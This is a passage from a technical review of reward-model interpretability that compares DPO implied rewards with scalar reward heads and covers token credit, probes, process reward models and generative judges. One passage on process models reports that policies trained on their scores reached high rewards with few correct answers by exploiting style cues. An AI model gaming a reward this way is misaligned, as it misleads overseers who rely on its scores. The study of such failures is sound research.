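Razin and colleagues derive the difference between scalar heads and implied rewards, outlined in the section on transfer, from a single gradient step. They train only the output stage on a comparison between $y_c$ and $y_r$, and ask how the step changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate and $g = \sigma(r(x,y_r)-r(x,y_c))$, which is close to 0 when the model already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. For a scalar head, the change is

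$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\;\, h_{\bar x,\bar y}\cdot\big(h_{x,y_c}-h_{x,y_r}\big)$$

The score of $\bar y$ rises if its hidden state aligns more closely with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. The words in the responses affect the score only through the hidden states they produce.

For the implied reward, the update compares every position $k$ of $\bar y$ with every position $l$ of the two training responses. Leaving out terms of order $\eta^2$,

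$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\beta^2\Big[\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_c)\; h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}\cdot h_{x,y_{c,<l}} \;-\; \sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y_r)\; h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}\cdot h_{x,y_{r,<l}}\Big]$$

The hidden states still matter, but a coefficient now multiplies each comparison between them. For a training response $v$, it is

$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_l] - \pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l}) - \pi_\theta(v_l\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \sum_t \pi_\theta(t\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(t\mid x,v_{<l})$$

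The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two subtract the probability of each token in the other's context, and the last measures how similar the model's predictions are in the two contexts. The coefficient lies between −2 and 2 and is positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it can be negative, most likely when each token is also probable in the other's context, as synonyms often are.

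A small example shows the sign change. Suppose the model can answer only "yes", "sure" or "no", and in both contexts it gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The last term is then $0.16+0.16+0.04=0.36$. If training raises "yes", the coefficients are

- $1-0.4-0.4+0.36=0.56$ for "yes",
- $0-0.4-0.4+0.36=-0.44$ for "sure",
- $0-0.2-0.4+0.36=-0.24$ for "no".

If the hidden states are aligned, raising "yes" lowers its synonym "sure" more than it lowers the opposite answer, "no", because "yes" and "sure" compete for the same probability. Training also lowers "no", the rejected answer, which gives some of that probability back. The total changes from the whole comparison are 0.80 for "yes", −0.20 for "sure" and −1.20 for "no". A scalar head trained on the same comparison would raise the score of "sure" if the hidden state for "sure" resembled that for "yes".

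This difference affects attribution methods. A feature that represents agreement can raise a scalar head's score for every response that activates it, whereas the same feature can raise the implied reward for one wording of agreement and lower it for another.

### The theorem on unseen tokens

The total for "sure" equals $\pi_\theta(\text{no}) - \pi_\theta(\text{yes})$, which doesn't depend on the word "sure", so any other token outside the comparison would change by the same amount. Two such tokens therefore stay tied, which is the core of the theorem in the section on transfer.

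Besides the frozen hidden states and single-token responses described there, the proof by Razin and colleagues relies on three conditions:

- Gradient descent uses a small enough learning rate.
- Both kinds of reward are able to rank all the training pairs correctly.
- The reference model is the policy as it was before training.

The implied reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 0.5, but the scalar head's direction converges to the max-margin separator, which is the shortest vector $u$ for which $u\cdot(h_{x,y_c}-h_{x,y_r})\ge 1$ on every training pair. So after enough training, the head correctly ranks every test pair that this vector ranks correctly.

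The restriction to unseen responses is essential. Razin and colleagues cite Im and Li (2025), who proved under similar conditions that implied rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the responses stay the same. Real responses are longer and reuse many of the same tokens, and normal training changes the hidden states as well. Razin and colleagues' theorem therefore isolates one mechanism and does not predict a working model's accuracy.

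### Paraphrases

The controlled experiment from the section on transfer trained all the parameters. Razin and colleagues took statements from a dataset about agreeableness, used 80 as training prompts and 40 as test prompts, and repeated the experiment with four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A typical chosen response was "A truthful reply is yes", and a typical rejected one was "My judgement: no". The implied rewards failed on paraphrases for both the training prompts (accuracy 0.022) and the test prompts (0.019).

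This is much worse than the ties in the theorem. In longer responses, the chosen and rejected tokens follow different contexts, so the terms that cancelled for single tokens no longer cancel, and negative coefficients can push paraphrases in the wrong direction.

The wording of the paraphrases may also have contributed to the near-total reversal. Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My", and so do both paraphrases that express agreement ("My response would be certainly" and "My response would be absolutely"). The paraphrases that express disagreement begin with "I", as none of the training responses do. An implied reward that had learned to penalise "My" as a first word would get these pairs wrong for that reason alone. It would still be relying on a surface cue, which the scalar heads avoided, but the reversal might not occur with paraphrases that begin differently.

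### Six models under two kinds of shift

For the larger comparison, Razin and colleagues trained six models on 2,000 pairs of chatbot responses or 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions. Both kinds of reward ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so the differences in the table come from how they generalise. The last column gives the accuracy of a generative judge scored by its probability of "Yes".

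| Training data | Test data | Scalar head | Implied reward | "Yes" judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 0.752 | 0.646 | 0.714 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.666 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 | 0.616 |
| Mathematics | Same source | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics benchmark | 0.988 | 0.515 | 0.918 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 | 0.563 |

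On English paraphrases of the chat responses, the scalar head was more accurate than the implied reward in all 18 comparisons (six models with three random seeds each), averaging 0.687 against 0.579. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning, so changes of meaning are unlikely to explain the gap. The drop in accuracy from the original responses to the paraphrases was far smaller than in the controlled experiment.

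Whether implied rewards or scalar heads do better on the mathematics part of RewardBench depends on the training data. After training on chat, the implied rewards ranked 73.7% of its pairs correctly and the scalar heads 51.3%. After training on the other mathematics dataset, the scalar heads reached 98.8% and the implied rewards 51.5%. Razin and colleagues treat the benchmark as a new domain for the models trained on chat and as a change of wording for those trained on mathematics. Their theory predicts that the scalar head will do better when only the wording changes, but it doesn't explain why the implied reward does so much better in the new domain, which they leave to future work.

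Earlier evidence agrees only in part. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implied reward with a scalar reward head on three models of about 2 and 7 billion parameters in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They found no clear difference on held-out data from the training source, where the scalar head did better in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, it did better in more than 90%. The implied reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average across five settings and 7% lower at most.

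Some of these tests changed the prompts and not just the wording. For example, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, where the implied reward again did worse. This seems to conflict with the advantage Razin and colleagues found for the implied reward in new domains. However, Lin and colleagues tested a smaller domain shift, since summarising news is much closer to summarising Reddit posts than mathematics is to chat. They also used different learning rates and numbers of training passes for the two kinds of reward, while Razin and colleagues kept these the same.

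The difference in accuracy also affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. The final win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the scalar head and 11.1% with the implied reward.

Published models show a similar ordering. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, the implied reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO scored 55.4 on average, while four scalar reward models scored between 61.9 and 70.0. These models had different training data, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of the output stage.

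### Rival explanations

One rival explanation is that an implied reward has a harder job than a scalar head. DPO raises the probability of chosen responses, so the model might have to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. Razin and colleagues prove that this is unnecessary. An implied reward can place every correct response above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ even if

$$\pi_\theta(\text{correct}\mid x) \le e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct}\mid x)$$

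With $\beta=0.1$ and the margin of 0.24 from the arithmetic example, the factor is $e^{2.4}\approx 11$. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a million attempts, the policy would need to write one at most 11 times in a million.

They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is generally hard. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 1,000 graphs of ten points each, with a valid route as the chosen response and an invalid one as the rejected response. On 200 new graphs, the implied reward had an accuracy of 0.993, compared with 0.980 for the scalar head. When asked to write a route for each graph, the same policy produced no valid routes. An explanation of how this reward distinguishes valid routes from invalid ones would therefore not explain how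 the policy writes routes.

The implied reward also differs from a scalar head in using the hidden states at every position and subtracting a reference model's log-probabilities, and either difference could matter. Razin and colleagues trained one scalar head on the average of all the response's hidden states, and one implied reward without a reference model. Each variant behaved much like its standard version. This test covered only one 8-billion-parameter model trained on chat data, but it suggests that the weakness under rewording doesn't come from the reference model.

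The "Yes" judge is a further test because its reward is also a token probability. In the controlled experiment it ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, as the scalar heads did, and the table shows that it behaved like them under most shifts. The judge reads the response as part of its input and always scores the same token, "Yes", so its update depends mainly on the similarity of hidden states. The coefficient for a good training response lies between 0 and 2, so it never reverses the effect of that similarity, but the coefficient for a bad response can be positive or negative.

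An implied reward is therefore sensitive to wording because it treats the response's own tokens as the output, not because it uses token probabilities. The judges were trained with a different loss, based on separate labels for the chosen and rejected responses. They also gave their verdicts without first writing reasons, so the result may not hold for judges that reason in text.

### Credit for single tokens

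The implied reward is a sum of scaled log-ratios, one per token, so each term can serve as that token's attribution. This is only one of many equivalent ways to divide the reward, as the section on what the data fix explained. Researchers have nevertheless asked whether the largest terms fall on the words that made a response better or worse.

Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO and coloured the tokens of two answers by their log-ratios, which singled out the erroneous statements. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a less successful case, in which the prompt asks for the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and for the first number in the new arrangement. The DPO-trained model gave a lower reward to some wrong tokens, such as "13", but its rewards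 were nearly uniform and did not emphasise the decisive phrase "descending order".

These examples are hand-picked, so they show only that log-ratios sometimes identify the important words. It is also unclear whether "descending order" should receive the credit. A more objective check would replace only that phrase and measure how far the response's total implied reward falls.

To assign credit to tokens more precisely, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4 edit each rejected response only where it needed improvement, using the original chosen response as a guide. They then trained on pairs of edited and rejected responses, with extra weight on the tokens that differed. The resulting model emphasised the decisive words in the example. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was only slightly higher than ordinary DPO's (73.6% against 72.2%), although the credit in the example looked quite different.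 Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether token credit is right.

They also found that the first token of a wrong passage usually had a low probability under the policy, while later tokens had higher ones. Once a response has begun a mistaken phrase, the rest follows naturally. Credit based on probabilities may therefore go to the word that begins an error and not to the words that state it.

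Token credit also changes during training. *Se-DPO* tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 15 checkpoints of ordinary DPO. The 20% of tokens with the largest absolute rewards overlapped by only 56% between early and late training. Random selections would overlap by 20%, so the early ranking only partly predicted the late one. An attribution computed at one checkpoint may therefore not hold at a later one.

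Part of the instability is noise. *Se-DPO* measured how much each token's reward varied over the second half of training and found that this variation correlated strongly (0.86) with the reference model's uncertainty about the next token. Where the reference model spreads its probability over many tokens, a small change in the policy can shift the log-ratio considerably. A large log-ratio can therefore reflect either a learned preference or an uncertain reference model. The correlation weakened for tokens with large rewards, so uncertainty alone doesn't identify which rewards are unreliable.

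*Se-DPO* uses both quantities to weight tokens during training. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, token weights that kept changing raised the win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%. Freezing the token weights early gave 41.2%. But the model's score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. As with SHAP and LIME, these results don't show whether tokens get the right credit.

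Scores for unfinished responses have a related problem. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits the log-ratio of a complete response, while developers who want step-by-step rewards use its value partway through. Training does not directly fit the partial sums at those intermediate points.

### What a probe on a DPO-trained model shows

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023), logistic regression probes on DPO-trained models predicted whether the fine-tuning feedback was positive or negative with at least 99.8% accuracy, using compressed activations from five MLP layers. The paper presents this as evidence that the probes recover the feedback patterns the models have learned.

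The result establishes only that the label is decodable. Positive and negative feedback usually go to recognisably different texts, and the model may have represented that difference before DPO. Running the same probe on the reference model would be a useful control. If both models encode politeness in the same way and respond to it equally, its effects on their log-probabilities cancel out in the reward.

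Even that control is not conclusive, because DPO could change how later layers use the representation of politeness without changing the representation itself. The probe would then be equally accurate on both networks, even though politeness now affects the reward.

A probe meant to explain a token's implied reward should read the hidden states that precede the token, because the policy computes the token's probability one position earlier. With a scalar head, a researcher would probe the state after the last token. In a DPO-trained model, that state can influence the implied reward only if the score includes the marker that ends the response.

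One could also train a probe to predict the implied reward. Neither network computes this reward, which comes from subtracting their log-probabilities outside both. An accurate probe would show that something in the policy's activations correlates with that difference, not that the policy stores a reward and uses it.

In the paraphrase experiment, a probe ranked responses far more accurately than the implied rewards did. Razin and colleagues computed the max-margin separator from the original responses, using the models' hidden states before any reward training. This separator, which works as a linear probe for agreement, ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the others. The implied rewards trained from the same models ranked about 2% correctly. Training may have altered the hidden states, but they contained the information needed to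 rank the pairs before it began.

To test whether a property influences the implied reward, a researcher has to change it in the policy's activations before the relevant tokens, leave the reference model unchanged, and measure the change in the log-ratio. *MetaSteer* describes a simple approximation that suggests where to intervene. It treats the DPO-trained model's final hidden state as the original state plus a fixed shift, $h_0(x) + \alpha\, d^\star$. If adding this shift to the reference model reproduced most of the log-ratios on new responses, $d^\star$ would summarise what DPO changed. *MetaSteer* notes that a fixed shift cannot represent arbitrary context-dependent behaviour, and the sign changes in the training update give reason to expect such behaviour.

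## Attribution and probing in process reward models

A process reward model applies its head after every step of a solution, so most of the tools for scalar heads also run on it. The tools' results are harder to interpret because process reward models with the same architecture can estimate different things.

### Three meanings of a step score

A step score can estimate whether the step is correct, how likely the solution is to reach the correct answer, or how much the step changed that likelihood. Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, whose sum is 210. The probabilities in the table are invented.

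| Step | Correct? | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any step | | 0.80 | |
| 1. "I will add the numbers one at a time." | Yes | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 2. "The numbers from 1 to 10 sum to 54." | No (55) | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| 3. "As a check, the formula gives 20 × 21 / 2 = 210." | Yes | 0.95 | +0.65 |
| 4. "The sum is 210." | Yes | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Step 1 is correct, but it lowers the chance of success more than the mistake in step 2 does, because adding twenty numbers one by one creates many chances for error. Step 4 would get the highest success score but changes almost nothing.

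He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, define a step's effect for coding agents, which are language models that work on software by searching and reading its files. Let $Y$ be the final outcome, $A_t$ the action at step $t$, and $\tau_{1:t-1}$ everything that happened before it. The effect of replacing action $a$ with $a'$ is

$$\theta_t(a,a') = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_{A_t=a'} - Y_{A_t=a} \,\big|\, \tau_{1:t-1}\big]$$

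where $Y_{A_t=a}$ is the outcome that would follow if the agent took action $a$. They also define the expected outcome after each step, $v_t = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \tau_{1:t}]$, and its change, $\Delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1}$. The changes add up to the final outcome minus the initial expectation, which in the example is $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$.

A success score estimates $v_t$, not either of these differences. The two differences also differ in value. Suppose the policy starts with the formula two times in three, with a 0.95 chance of success, and otherwise adds the numbers one at a time, with a 0.50 chance. Its average chance of success is 0.80. If step 1 starts adding the numbers, the change for that step is 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30, while replacing it with the formula would raise the chance of success by 0.45.

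Measuring effects also takes many continuations. With eight sampled before step 1 and eight after, the estimated change of −0.30 would have a standard error of about 0.23. He and colleagues ran eight continuations from each of 190 points in 38 tasks, in which the agent had to find the files that a bug fix needed to change. Only 5.3% of the estimated effects were significant at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The steps may still have had effects, since all eight continuations had the same outcome at half of the points and the estimates were very coarse.

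### How labels select a meaning

Human annotators fill in the "Correct?" column by marking each step as right or wrong. Sampled continuations estimate the chance of success, and the labels depend on how the developer converts that estimate. If a step is labeled positive when at least one of eight continuations succeeds, step 2 gets a positive label with probability $1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$, even though it is wrong.

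A language model can also supply the labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and uses the probability that a language model assigns to that sign. To score step $j$ as the first error, it adds the log-probabilities of a plus after every earlier step and a minus after step $j$. The resulting labels measure correctness, as far as the language model can recognise it.

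Showing a judge later steps can change which step it blames. He et al. kept the judge and its instructions fixed and varied only whether it could see the steps after the one it was assessing. When it could, the blame moved to a later step in 59 of 70 cases, by an average of 54% of the length of the run. Two other judges showed the same shift on a smaller set. A judge that sees the consequences of a step is no longer estimating the step's effect from the information available at the time.

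He et al. similarly object that labels from sampled continuations bring in information from later steps. This objection applies if someone reads the label as the step's effect, but not if they read it as a success score, because averaging over fresh continuations gives an unbiased estimate of $v_t$.

Some process reward models make their prediction target explicit or change it further. Among the models Zheng and colleagues survey, BiRM predicts both the correctness of the steps so far and the probability of future success. BiPRM reads the solution from right to left as well as from left to right, so later steps affect the scores of earlier ones. Attribution for a BiPRM step score can therefore credit text that the policy had not yet written when it produced that step.

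### What a probe learns from the labels

A probe fitted to success labels may learn to recognise awkward methods or hard problems, and can score well without detecting any mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from probes on policies. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict from a model's hidden states whether its solution would reach a wrong answer. After the first step, the probe on a 3-billion-parameter model ranked a failing solution above a successful one 79% of the time. A classifier that used the words of the first step did so 59% of the time.

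They interpret this as hidden awareness of errors. But the first step may contain no error, and the hidden state may just encode how hard the problem is. When they compared complete right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the wrong ones still scored clearly higher in three of four models, though with only 13 to 24 problems per model. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the whole signal, but they didn't control for it in the early prediction.

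Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, show how much a probe's training design can matter. They sampled continuations along wrong solutions from 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. In some solutions, the chance of success dropped to 10% or less at a particular step and never recovered. In others, called near misses, a right answer remained reachable throughout.

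Two probes then read the same hidden states of the larger model. The probe trained on final answers rated a solution with such a fatal step more likely to be correct than a near miss in 76% of random pairs. The probe trained on the success rates of wrong solutions did so in only 40%. The probes also differed in which steps they could read and how training weighted them, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. But both rankings can be read from the same activations, so neither shows how the model itself distinguishes the two kinds of failure.

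No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that used only the length of the solution. One reason may be that the definition of a fatal step depends on whether the chance of success recovers later, so a probe that reads only the text so far may lack the information it needs.

Labels determine what a process reward model's score predicts as well as what a probe on that model predicts. If the model was trained with success labels, a correctness probe should disagree with the model's score at step 1 of the example, even if both are accurate.

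### Features tied to inflated scores

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find features that raise the scores of wrong steps. It studied two process reward models with 7 billion parameters: Math-Shepherd, which learned from sampled continuations, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In one example, a step with the impossible constraint 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 scored 0.973.

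They trained one autoencoder per layer on activations from more than 190,000 solution steps. They then labelled steps as inflated if they were wrong but had high scores. For each feature, they compared the average activation on inflated steps with the average on all other steps, and kept the feature if the difference was more than four times its standard error.

The correction sets the selected features to a value $z$, decodes the edited features into a hidden state, and lets the model compute a new score $R(x; z)$. It repeats this for a range of values and averages the scores according to how often each value occurs in the data:

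$$\hat R(x) = \sum_z P(z)\, R(x; z)$$

Suppose a feature is inactive on 75% of steps, and a step would score 0.6 without it and 0.9 with it. The corrected score is $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.675$, whether or not the step activates the feature.

Song and colleagues used the corrected scores to guide beam search, in which a policy proposes several next steps and the search keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores. With Math-Shepherd, average accuracy over three policies rose from 55.1% to 58.6% on the MATH benchmark and from 76.7% to 78.6% on grade-school problems. With the Qwen model, it rose from 59.5% to 61.9% on MATH and from 79.2% to 80.5% on grade-school problems. Accuracy improved for all twelve combinations of process model, policy and benchmark.

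The correction lowered the scores of inflated steps by about 0.04 on average and barely changed the others. Editing randomly chosen features in the same way had almost no effect on scores, so the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't explain the drop. This is good evidence that the selected features influence the score. However, the control measured only score changes, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy gain depends on choosing these features.

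The causal interpretation is less secure. Song and colleagues treat the features as confounders, such as style or length, that affect both the wording of a step and its training label. Inside the trained model, however, the text activates a feature, which then changes the score. Averaging over the feature's values blocks this path, as ablation does. If the score were linear in the feature, averaging would give the same result as fixing the feature at its mean. The correction would also remove the influence of a feature that carried legitimate evidence about the step.

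The selection doesn't rule that out, because the comparison group mixes correct steps with wrong steps that had low scores. A feature that detects errors could pass the test, but so could one that merely accompanies high scores. Comparing inflated steps with correct steps that have the same score would be stricter. The autoencoders were also not very sparse. In layer 16 of Math-Shepherd, an average of about 3,600 out of 33,000 features were active, too many for a short list of named features to describe a hidden state.

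### From step scores to token credit

A step can contain hundreds of tokens. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, divide its score among them without training another model. If $E$ is the sequence of token embeddings and $R(E)$ the score, they define the influence of token $i$ as the drop in the score when a null token replaces it:

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)\cdot(e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

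Computing the exact drop requires running the reward model once per token. The approximation on the right is the gradient attribution from the section on transfer, applied to the embeddings. A single backward pass computes it for every token. The null token is the padding token, which almost never appears inside a solution.

The approximation can be far off when the score is a probability close to 1. Suppose a step has log-odds of 6, and replacing one token would lower them by 8. The score would fall from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88, but the slope at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.02. Within one step, the flat slope shrinks every token's estimate by the same factor, so it does not change their relative shares. Those shares can still be wrong because the log-odds are not linear in the embeddings.

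The shares are what Wu and colleagues use. With $R_s$ for the score of step $s$, the reward for token $i$ in that step is

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j} |I_j|}\, R_s$$

where $j$ runs over the tokens of the step and $\eta$ is 0.5 by default. The absolute values discard the direction of the influence. Take a step with a score of 1 and two tokens with influences of +0.3 and −0.1. Their rewards are 1.375 and 1.125, so even the token that lowered the score gets a bonus. The formula also divides the whole bonus among the tokens of the current step, even if the score depends mainly on an earlier one.

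A policy with 7 billion parameters averaged 48.0% across seven mathematics benchmarks when trained on final answers alone, 50.6% with step scores added, and 53.8% with the token rewards. This improvement doesn't show that the attribution is faithful. Keeping the sign of the influence should help if the estimates credit the right tokens, but it lowered the average to 52.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that positive and negative terms may be out of balance within a step, which could also be true of faithful estimates.

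The choice of null token also affected the average, which fell to 52.5% with the mean of all token embeddings, 51.4% with a vector of zeros, and 50.3% with the token that marks the end of a response. Each baseline gives a different definition of influence, and the labels don't determine how the model scores a solution with a padding token in the middle. A direct test of faithfulness would replace tokens one at a time in a sample of solutions and compare the measured drops in score with the estimates. Replacing them with plausible alternatives would also test whether the padding token is a reasonable baseline.

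### Wrong steps with high scores

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) reports that process reward models give too much credit to wrong steps that look plausible, whether they output a number directly or write out their assessment. The table shows the share of right and wrong steps that each model accepted on PRMBench, a benchmark of step errors.

| Model | Type | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Difference |
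|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | Scoring head | 95.5% | 78.8% | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Scoring head | 95.4% | 69.3% | 26.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | Generative | 83.3% | 49.1% | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o | General model as judge | 82.9% | 41.8% | 41.1 |
| GenPRM-7B | Generative | 52.3% | 26.1% | 26.2 |

GenPRM is an exception because it rejects most wrong steps but also nearly half of the right ones. The difference between these two rejection rates is almost the same as for the Qwen model, so the two models separate right from wrong steps about equally well at their usual thresholds. They differ mainly in how often they reject steps overall.

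Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias to unbalanced training labels. In PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of human step labels, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout. The usual loss scores each step separately, so a model can lower its loss by favouring "correct".

Their remedy, PRISM, trains the model to score a correct step above an incorrect one that follows the same earlier steps. It also uses later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. With training that moves from easy pairs to hard ones, the Qwen model accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, and rejected 12.7% of right steps, up from 4.3%. The difference in the table's last column would rise from 26 to 40, so the model became both stricter and better at telling right steps from wrong ones.

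Their own comparison casts some doubt on label imbalance as the main cause. The extended data should be balanced, since each pair contains one right and one wrong step, but training on them with the ordinary loss lowered the share of accepted wrong steps only to 67.0%. Training on a smaller set of pairs with the pairwise loss lowered it to 61.1%, which suggests that the form of the loss matters more than the label counts.

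PRISM also changes what the score means, because the model learns whether a step belongs at this point in the solution. A true step can count as wrong if it comes too early. The loss compares only steps that follow the same text, so an attribution to the problem or the earlier steps has the same arbitrary offset as in a scalar head trained on comparisons.

Style explains only part of the inflated scores. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari et al., 2026) found that changing the style of solutions moved process models' scores by less than 0.1, while the models detected corrupted logic inconsistently. Yet policies trained on these scores reached rewards above 0.9 with fewer than 4% of answers correct, and style accounted for 43% of the gain in reward. An attribution computed on ordinary solutions can therefore underestimate a cue that a policy later learns to exploit.

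Process models also fail in different ways. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (*EST-PRM*, 2026) rewrote solutions without changing their final answers and tested five process-style models on 4,687 of them. The rewrites inflated scores or made them less sensitive to correctness, in patterns that differed between models, so an explanation of one model's errors may not hold for another.

A missed error is harder to explain with attribution than a bonus for a surface cue. If a model gives a wrong step a high score because it fails to detect the mistake, the mistake has no influence on the score to attribute to any component. Comparing the step with a corrected version would show almost no difference in score.

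### Step rewards from log-ratios

Process rewards, like the implied reward, can also be computed from the probabilities of two language models. Wu and colleagues describe two such methods. PRIME trains a reward model on final answers alongside the policy. It rewards each token with the log-ratio of the token's probability under the reward model to its probability under a reference model. SPRO uses the policy itself in place of the reward model.

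These rewards measure a change in expected outcome, unlike most step scores. Suppose the underlying reward is $Y$, equal to 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. If the trained model were optimal, the identity from the section on what the data fix would give, for the tokens of step $t$,

$$\beta \sum_{k \in \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi(y_k\mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x, y_{<k})} = V_t - V_{t-1}, \qquad V_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{Y/\beta}\mid \tau_{1:t}\big]$$

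This resembles $\Delta_t$, but $V_t$ replaces the ordinary average $v_t$ with one that gives more weight to successes. If the chances in the first table are those of the reference model and $\beta = 1$, the rewards for the four steps are −0.24, −0.20, +0.55 and +0.03. With $\beta = 0.1$, they are −0.047, −0.051, +0.115 and +0.005. Lowering $\beta$ moves the largest penalty from step 1 to step 2, although the solution and the chances of success are the same.

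Wu and colleagues object that SPRO's reward reflects how far the policy has moved from the reference model and doesn't directly measure whether a step is correct. At the optimum, that movement carries information about the expected outcome, but early in training the two models are nearly identical, so the log-ratios are close to zero for both good and bad steps.

On six mathematics and coding benchmarks, training on final answers alone averaged 33.5%, PRIME 36.0%, SPRO 38.4%, and the token attribution method of Wu and colleagues 40.7%. The last method also used a separately trained process model to judge steps, so the ranking doesn't isolate the quality of the token credit. Explaining a log-ratio reward, like explaining a DPO-trained model, involves two networks and no fixed reward direction.

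### Scalar-head tools at the level of steps

Nadaf built reward-lens for models that give each response one score. If a process model has a linear head, the lens and the direct breakdown by component also work at the end of each step. Both should target the log-odds rather than the probability, because the log-odds are linear in the final hidden state. Many process models output two numbers, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". In that case, the reward direction is the difference between the weight vectors for the two outputs.

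Other heads have no such direction. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* puts a small two-layer network between the hidden state and the two outputs. A component's effect on the score then depends on what the other components have added to the hidden state, so direct contributions no longer add up to the log-odds, although gradient attribution and patching still work.

Attributing the score of a whole solution requires a further choice. Let the step probabilities be $p_t = \sigma(u_t)$, and let the solution's score be their product $P$. A small change $\delta_t$ in each step's log-odds changes the logarithm of the score by

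$$\delta \log P \approx \sum_t (1-p_t)\,\delta_t$$

Wrong answer B in the first section had step probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.10, so the weights are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.90. If a component adds the same small amount to the log-odds of all three steps, the last step accounts for 97% of the change in the product. It accounts for 75% of the change if the solution's score is the mean of the step scores, and all of it if the score is the minimum. A component that matters only for the first step can therefore look important or negligible depending on the formula that combines the step scores, which is not part of the network.

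Patching requires pairs of texts, and chosen and rejected responses can differ from the first word. The pairs in PRISM would suit patching better because they share everything before the step being compared. The activations up to that point match, so only the competing steps need to be aligned.

Breaking down the score at the end of a step also doesn't show how much of it comes from earlier steps, since attention has already mixed their information into the hidden state. To measure this, a researcher could patch the activations of step $k$ and record the score of every later step $t$. This would produce a table of how each step affects later scores, which can't be made for a model that gives only one score per response. The table could show whether a low score at step 4 comes from step 4 itself or from a mistake in step 2.

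## Generative judges: verdict tokens, written reasons and the components behind them

Unlike a process reward model, which outputs its scores at known positions, a generative judge outputs text, so a researcher must first decide which quantity in that text to explain.

### Three explanation targets

The simplest target is the log-odds of the verdict. Suppose a judge compares two responses and has to answer "A" or "B". If $h$ is the final hidden state just before the verdict, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the two letters' rows in the output matrix, the log-odds are

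$$\ell = d\cdot h, \qquad d = u_A - u_B$$

This is linear in $h$, so, as with a scalar head, a component that adds $o_c$ to $h$ contributes $d\cdot o_c$, where $d$ is the verdict direction.

When a judge rates a response from 1 to 5, a researcher can use the expected rating, $E=\sum_r r\,p_r$, where $p_r$ is the probability of rating $r$ among the five rating tokens. It has no fixed direction, because its slope depends on the current probabilities:

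$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial h} = \sum_r p_r\,(r-E)\,u_r$$

If the judge splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5, the slope is $0.25\,(u_5-u_4)$; if it does so between 1 and 2, the slope is $0.25\,(u_2-u_1)$. A component can therefore raise the ratings of good responses without changing those of bad ones. If the judge puts nearly all its probability on one rating, the slope is close to zero.

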